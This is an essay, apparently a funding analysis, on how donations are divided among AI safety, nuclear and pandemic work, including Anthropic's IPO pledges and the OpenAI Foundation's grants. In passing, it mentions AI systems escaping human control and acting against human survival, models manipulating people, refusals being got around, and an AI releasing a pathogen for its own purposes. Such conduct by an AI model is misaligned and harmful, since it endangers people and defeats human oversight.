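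His reasoning is sound, within limits. The expected benefit of a plan for feeding people after a disaster rises in proportion to the chance that people will need it, even though the plan does not make the disaster less likely. The size of the increase depends on the multiplier, and the multiplier for nuclear war, the disaster most closely linked to his charity's work, is the least certain number in the argument. The case for preparing for cyberattacks on power grids is stronger, since AI systems have already shown that they can break into networks. Food reserves would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control and was working against people's survival, so a donor who fears that outcome most has less reason to accept the comparison.

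### Which AI spending reduces the other risks

Only some AI safety work bears on pandemics or nuclear war. The clearest help comes from safeguards against misuse: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access to the most capable models, and protection against model theft. Testing what models know about pathogens also helps identify which ones need these safeguards.

The trial gives a rough idea of what the filters could have prevented in 2025, because the participants used models without them. If AI made a typical task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, even perfect filters could only have removed that advantage. Filters become more valuable as models get better at helping, but they work only on models whose developers use them, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its restrictions. SecureBio concludes that the world needs defences that don't depend on any one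 company's safeguards.

Much alignment research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems do what people intend, which does not protect against someone who intends to make a weapon. It helps with pandemics in narrower ways, such as by making a model's refusals harder to get around or preventing an AI system from releasing a pathogen for its own purposes. Coefficient's large grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI may be excellent ways to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but little of that money would also count as pandemic spending.

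Smaller grants show the same pattern. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and its donors, worth about $1.16 million. Two groups that test whether AI models manipulate people received $700,000. Another $63,000 paid for a public dashboard of test results, and $100,000 paid for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. A Berlin nonprofit that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity received $301,600. Only this last grant has an obvious benefit for pandemic work, and none of the five concerned nuclear command. Founders Pledge also helped set up the nuclear consortium, so it evidently does not expect its AI grants to deal with nuclear risk.

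Reducing the nuclear dangers from AI mostly requires action by defence ministries and legislatures rather than safety research at AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States keep AI out of launch decisions and build special tests for nuclear software, covering false alarms, hostile manipulation and how well the humans and the AI perform as a team. It also wants agencies to conduct a new review before tools bought for maintenance are used in decisions about war. Donors can pay for experts and meetings that press governments to act, and the money could come from a nuclear budget as easily as an AI one.

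Work to slow the AI race between countries is the main exception. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about preventive war, an agreement that made governments less afraid of losing that race would reduce both AI risk and nuclear risk.

### Biosecurity under an AI label

Whether money counts as AI spending or pandemic spending also depends on how funders label it. A group that monitors sewage for new viruses can describe its work as public health or as protection against pathogens designed with AI. The AI label does no harm if it brings in money for the same monitoring, but it does harm if a funder pays only for the parts that involve AI, or if good projects that can't use the label get nothing.

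The OpenAI Foundation runs its biological programme under the heading of AI resilience. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads that work, explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI could help people create many kinds of biological threat, so the foundation will favour defences that work whatever the pathogen. His examples include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and better detection of outbreaks, all of which would be useful against a natural flu pandemic. The foundation says it wants to prepare society for natural outbreaks as well as those that AI makes possible.

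Its $17.2 million grant to SecureBio, for example, supports the sequencing of genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which germs to look for. The grant is meant to cut the time from taking a sample to having a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend the swab programme to three more cities. Coefficient Giving supported the same work earlier. Good Ventures lists a grant of $3.43 million in February 2025 for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, as the detection project was then known, so the grant made under the AI label was about five times as large. SecureBio argues that AI makes the work urgent, but a system that could detect an unknown virus in three days would also have been valuable in 2019, when Covid-19 emerged.

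The grant also has other drawbacks. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, their boards are almost identical, and a separate team at SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers. The grant pays only for detection and places no limits on what SecureBio can publish, but a member of the detection staff still worried that OpenAI might point to it to escape pressure for more expensive safety measures. In the illustrative example, better defences cut the chance of a pandemic from 3 to 2 per cent. If they also led companies to relax, and the chance without the defences rose to 3.5 per cent, the defences would cut it only to 2.33 per cent and lose a third of their benefit.

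Governments also fund biological preparedness under the label of AI security. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government will put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security. The lab's first tasks, finding new biological threats early and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, are ordinary pandemic preparedness done with new tools. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million between them in credits, model access and technical support rather than cash. Credits are less flexible than money, since a laboratory can't use them to buy masks or pay a nurse. The government hasn't said over what period it will spend its £100 million, so nobody can yet compare the sum with an annual health budget.

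The label can influence what people work on even when budgets grow. Todd's impression that biosecurity staff had turned towards AI would make sense if that is where the jobs are. But the stronger claim that biosecurity work gets money only as AI work is wrong for at least one big funder. In early 2025 Good Ventures listed $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-ultraviolet light, which can disinfect indoor air, and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving named both viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria among the biggest dangers. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

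Relabelling grants also distorts the totals. One $2.17 million grant appears in Good Ventures' list of biosecurity grants but is categorised as AI risk. If an analyst files the SecureBio grant under AI because of the programme it came from, the recorded total for pandemic work falls by $17.2 million, a quarter of the private biosecurity money traced for 2025. AI's share of giving then rises even though no pandemic researcher has lost funding.

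Nuclear specialists have fewer ways to use the AI safety label, though some do. It fits a study of AI in missile warning, but it is much harder to apply to a study of how inspectors could count warheads on Russian submarines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* names the Carnegie Corporation, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the backers of work on AI and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's money for the Washington meeting also drew in staff of the federation's Nuclear Information Project, which tracks the world's arsenals. Nuclear work lost a little of their time if they would otherwise have been counting warheads, but it also gained something if the meeting produces better rules for warning systems.

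## New fortunes from AI companies and the limits on spending them well

Donors have to choose between AI, nuclear and pandemic work because their money is limited. AI companies have begun to make some of their owners and employees very rich. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, a record. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of what they own. If enough of that money went to nuclear and pandemic groups, they could end up better off than before, despite any funding they had lost to AI work.

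### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the issue price of $83 a share. The pledge has grown in value with the company. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same 80 per cent at about $38 billion, using Forbes's estimate of what each founder owned.

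Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is not an independent charity. The fund can give to nonprofits or pay communities that lose work to automation, but it can't use its shares for political contributions or lobbying. If the board agrees, it can receive another 2 per cent of the shares for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, the fund's stake was worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.

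Employees have also made pledges, and Anthropic matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. With the fund, this comes to about $156 billion. Adding the founders' $112 billion gives roughly $270 billion, although part of that total is valued at $95 a share and part at $83.

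Anthropic's own contribution seems the most certain part of the expected windfall. The company said in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges that staff made before 30 September. But the match depends on employees making their donations. The founders' pledge of 80 per cent also appears not to be contractually binding. Worthmore's *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the windfall speculative and says it is unclear whether founders and staff will honour pledges they made before the listing.

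Founders often keep shares to retain control of their company, but Anthropic's founders have less need to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, a majority of the seven founders will direct a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters. They would not lose that control just by giving away ordinary shares.

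Little of this money is available yet because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Any effect on nuclear or pandemic budgets is therefore likely to come later.

### From pledges to yearly giving

Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the most widely quoted projection in May 2026, before the listing. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and added Anthropic's pledges. It projected new giving of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The lower figure corresponds to spending 10 per cent a year of about $370 billion.

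Berger reached a similar figure of $40 billion by taking 10 per cent of about $400 billion, in a July 2026 discussion published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Coefficient Giving helps to fund Asterisk and would like to advise some of the new donors. Berger thought the new donors might spend faster than earlier philanthropists, so he did not find 10 per cent unreasonable. But he warned that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies, and that nobody knows how quickly the money will arrive. He also pointed out that $40 billion would equal about five Gates Foundations but add less than 10 per cent to American charitable giving.

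Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thought in the same discussion that the projection could be far too high or far too low. He said that in earlier waves of philanthropy the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. He also expected wealth advisers to steer Anthropic's staff towards donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich answered that, despite this average, some donors leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime.

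Reich thinks the projection is too low because donors who expect AI to bring an age of abundance in ten or twenty years have a strong reason to give now, since fewer causes may need charity afterwards.

The OpenAI Foundation seems to be starting slowly. In 2026, its first full year of large-scale giving, it plans to spend at least $1 billion, which is less than half a per cent of its $220 billion stake. Spending 10 per cent would take $22 billion. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $11 billion.

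### Would a bigger pot end the competition?

One per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be $370 million a year, about 12 times what private donors gave to nuclear security in 2024 by Todd's estimate. The result depends on how fast donors spend. The table applies different rates to Berger's $400 billion and supposes that nuclear work gets 1 per cent of whatever donors give:

| Share of the $400 billion given each year | Total giving | Nuclear work's 1 per cent | Compared with $30 million |
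|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | $40 million | 1.3 times |
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $60 million | 2 times |
| 5% | $20 billion | $200 million | 7 times |
| 10% | $40 billion | $400 million | 13 times |

Even at the slowest rate, nuclear giving would more than double if the new money came on top of the old. So the outcome depends mainly on whether the new donors would choose to give 1 per cent to nuclear work.

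Tallinn's fund is one guide to how donors who worry about catastrophes divide their money. In 2025 it gave between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent of its round to all the risks other than AI and biology. The same shares of $37 billion would be about $32 million to $310 million, which nuclear, food, asteroid and volcano work would have to split. Most of the new donors may give a smaller share than Tallinn's fund did, because they aren't comparing catastrophic risks.

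The little that is known about these funders' preferences gives nuclear groups few grounds for optimism. Roughly half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and none of its announced programmes is about nuclear weapons. The first commitment from Anthropic's fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The fund also bans lobbying, which would exclude some of the advocacy that nuclear groups consider their most useful work.

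Individual donors are harder to predict. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money will go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, have publicly promised to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, though Amodei and his sister Daniela have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined, but small compared with the 5,300 people Anthropic now employs.

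Ransohoff expects the new giving to focus on what she calls the "AI transition", according to a New York Times column carried by DT Next. KSL reports that global health and animal welfare groups are among those hoping for a share, and that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children, but it does not mention nuclear war.

Longview Philanthropy is the clearest route for donations from Anthropic's staff to reach nuclear work. Transformer lists it among the advisers likely to receive their donations, and it already has a fund and grantmakers for nuclear work. A donor who comes to Longview because of AI may at least hear the case for nuclear work, which is less likely at an adviser with no nuclear programme.

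*Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (Center for Global Development, 2026) is part of a series in which global health researchers propose other uses for the money, including a much larger vaccination effort and better care for mothers and newborns. Berger noted that $40 billion a year would only roughly replace what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025. If the new donors decide to fill that gap, they could spend the entire projected sum without funding any work on nuclear or biological risks.

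If the new donors ignore nuclear work, nuclear groups will be as short of money as before and will compete for people with a much richer AI safety field.

### Has AI safety more money than it can use?

Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can take in before the extra money buys much less. The limit can come from a shortage of good projects, of people to run them, or of grantmakers to find and check them.

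Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that together they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. If donors give the expected $1.8 billion in 2026, each of those people would have to grant an average of $30 million to $60 million. The same number of people would have granted an average of about $8 million to $17 million each from the half a billion dollars given in 2025. Hazell had worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and was arguing for more people to join the profession.

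Funding could also grow faster than the supply of good projects. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical AI safety at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But he also wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Hiring more grantmakers would not have solved that problem immediately.

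Coefficient now recruits founders to create the missing projects. Its Project Tailwind asks people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams. Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many effective altruist readers, publicised the project in September 2026. A foundation with a long queue of excellent applicants would have less need to recruit founders. But the offer does not prove that money is being wasted, since a new organisation could be an excellent use of $20 million.

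Some people involved in grantmaking still think money is short. The blogger thezvi (2025) has helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he says he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 saw more good applications than the fund could support. The fund gave away nearly twice as much in 2025 as in 2021, so the number of good projects had grown faster than its budget. This is evidence that a field's capacity to use money well can grow within a few years. But he was writing before AI safety funding more than tripled, and he said he didn't have time to investigate all the promising applications seriously.

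Several funders may compete to fund an AI safety group with a conventional research plan while a campaign group can't pay its staff. Astral Codex Ten said that billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered", but that partisan organisations and political candidates cannot accept some kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Thezvi also expected easily recognised opportunities to find funding, and advised donors to look for work that others would overlook.

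The new fortunes would make it harder to spend AI safety money well. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field's yearly funding would triple again, to about $5.5 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would then be worth a third of what it is in 2026. The drop could be larger for a few years, because training grantmakers and finding research directors takes time, and then shrink as the field catches up.

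Reich put the Gates Foundation's staff at roughly one or two thousand for about $9 billion a year, and Coefficient's at 180. At the Gates Foundation's ratio, spending $37 billion a year would take about 4,000 to 8,000 people. Reich thinks donors who want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff can usually manage only two of the three. He suggested that they give through an existing organisation such as Coefficient. That would put still more of the money in the hands of people who already favour AI safety over nuclear work.

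A 2026 commentary in Fortune, co-written by a nonprofit's chief executive, disputes the idea that charities can't handle money on this scale. It cites the 1.8 million American nonprofits that already use about $600 billion a year. This is a good argument for charity as a whole, since food banks and job training schemes can serve more people with more money, but it is weak evidence about AI safety, where few organisations do the work and many of them are new.

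If AI safety can't make good use of all the money on offer, donors could save some of it for later, fund weaker projects, or give it to other causes. Only the last would help nuclear and pandemic groups, and a donor who cares only about AI has no reason to choose it.

### How abundance could hurt other fields

A rich AI safety field could outbid other fields for staff. Suppose a nuclear think tank pays ten analysts $90,000 each and AI policy groups offer people with the same skills $180,000. Matching those offers would cost the think tank another $900,000 a year, more than the largest grant in the nuclear consortium's first round. Without that money, it would lose analysts to the AI groups or employ fewer at the higher salary.

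Founders face an even larger gap. The consortium's second call offers at most $1 million for a project, half of what Project Tailwind will pay to develop an idea. One Tailwind grant of $20 million would be nearly four times the consortium's entire first round. Someone who could start either an arms control group or an institute on verifying AI agreements would find it much easier to fund the institute. AI grantmakers also seek out founders, as Hazell describes, which can draw away people who had not thought of leaving their field.

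Hiring for AI safety doesn't always take people away from work on other risks. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Nuclear and pandemic groups would probably not have hired most of those people, so they lose little.

The supply of reviewers is the easiest limit to underestimate. The nuclear consortium's first grants averaged about $450,000, while a reviewer in AI safety can now grant tens of millions of dollars a year. If a foundation judges its staff by how much money they grant, or if the staff want to have the largest effect, good reviewers will move to AI. Thezvi wrote that he had to rely on rules of thumb when he was short of time, and a busy panel may do the same with proposals from unfamiliar fields.

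The same money could also benefit work on other risks. Coefficient wants to build up organisations that can handle more donors later, and a grantmaker who trained in AI work could move to biosecurity or nuclear work if a donor offered to pay. Better salaries for work on catastrophic risk may attract graduates who would otherwise have gone into finance. There is no good count of these movements in either direction.

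Expected future money also changes what donors should do now. Jeff Kaufman, who runs the detection work at SecureBio, argued that donations are worth more before a lot of new money arrives. Berger agrees that donors with cash should spend faster, because fewer good funding gaps may remain later. According to Observer, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation held about $10 billion in assets as of November 2025, so giving $2 billion a year would use it up in about five years without new money or investment gains. The case for giving early is strongest for causes that the new donors are likely to support. A small donor who cares about both AI and nuclear risk could give to AI safety before 2027 and to nuclear work afterwards, when AI groups may need her money less.

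### Money that depends on AI share prices

Anthropic's shares have moved sharply since the listing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that they fell 6 per cent before trading opened on their second day. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) gives the price as $73.85 on 25 November, below the issue price, and $106.45 at the close on 30 November. The shares closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December.

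The founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the lowest of these prices and about $163 billion at the highest. In eight days, its value changed by more than Berger projects everyone will give in a year. A charity can't plan salaries around this money until the donors have sold their shares.

Having several rich donors gives less protection than it seems to, because their fortunes tend to rise and fall together. On the evening of 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target by almost 20 per cent. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report, says that Anthropic's shares then fell to $115.11 in overnight trading and the chipmaker Nvidia's lost nearly 5 per cent. Bad news about OpenAI, the source of some donors' wealth, had also made donors with Anthropic shares poorer.

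This dependence has some advantages for AI safety. If AI progress stalls, share prices may fall along with the danger, so the field would have less money when it needs less. But a serious accident, or an agreement to slow development, could also push prices down. Safety groups would then lose money just as governments were asking them for help.

Nuclear and pandemic groups get no such partial protection, because a fall in AI shares does not make war or disease less likely. Nuclear grantmaking already lost one expected source of money this way when FTX collapsed in 2022. Kaufman sees an important difference between the two companies. FTX's grantees had to worry about returning their grants, but he expects charities to keep what they have received from Anthropic's staff even if the company later fails, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

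Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and holding the proceeds in other assets. A donor-advised fund would let them do this, but with the delays that worry Reich. The risk would be harder to avoid for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because its wealth is in the company's own stock and it receives more only when that stock rises.

### When AI wealth pays for the scrutiny of AI

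AI safety groups often evaluate the companies whose shares fund them. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and to require that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might do the reviews. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A nonprofit that kept donated shares would have a direct interest in Anthropic's share price. Even one that sold them immediately could be influenced by the prospect of further donations.

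TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Selling shares would stop a group's budget from rising and falling with the market, but it would not make a donor who works at Anthropic more willing to pay for criticism of the company.

Critics expect this to influence which AI groups get money. Transformer considers it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both want to halt advanced AI development, will receive little from sales of Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American organisation, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has a grievance as an unsuccessful applicant, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in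 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well.

Critics have a similar worry about the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* compares it with the foundations created from California's health insurers in the 1990s. Those insurers could become for-profit companies only after moving their charitable assets into separate institutions with their own governance, such as the California Endowment. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, remains closely tied to the company whose shares it holds.

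The conflict of interest matters less for most nuclear work. An institute that studies how to verify warhead counts doesn't evaluate Anthropic's models, so Anthropic's staff could fund it without compromising its independence. The exception is research on AI in military command systems, because the companies selling the software would have an interest in the findings.
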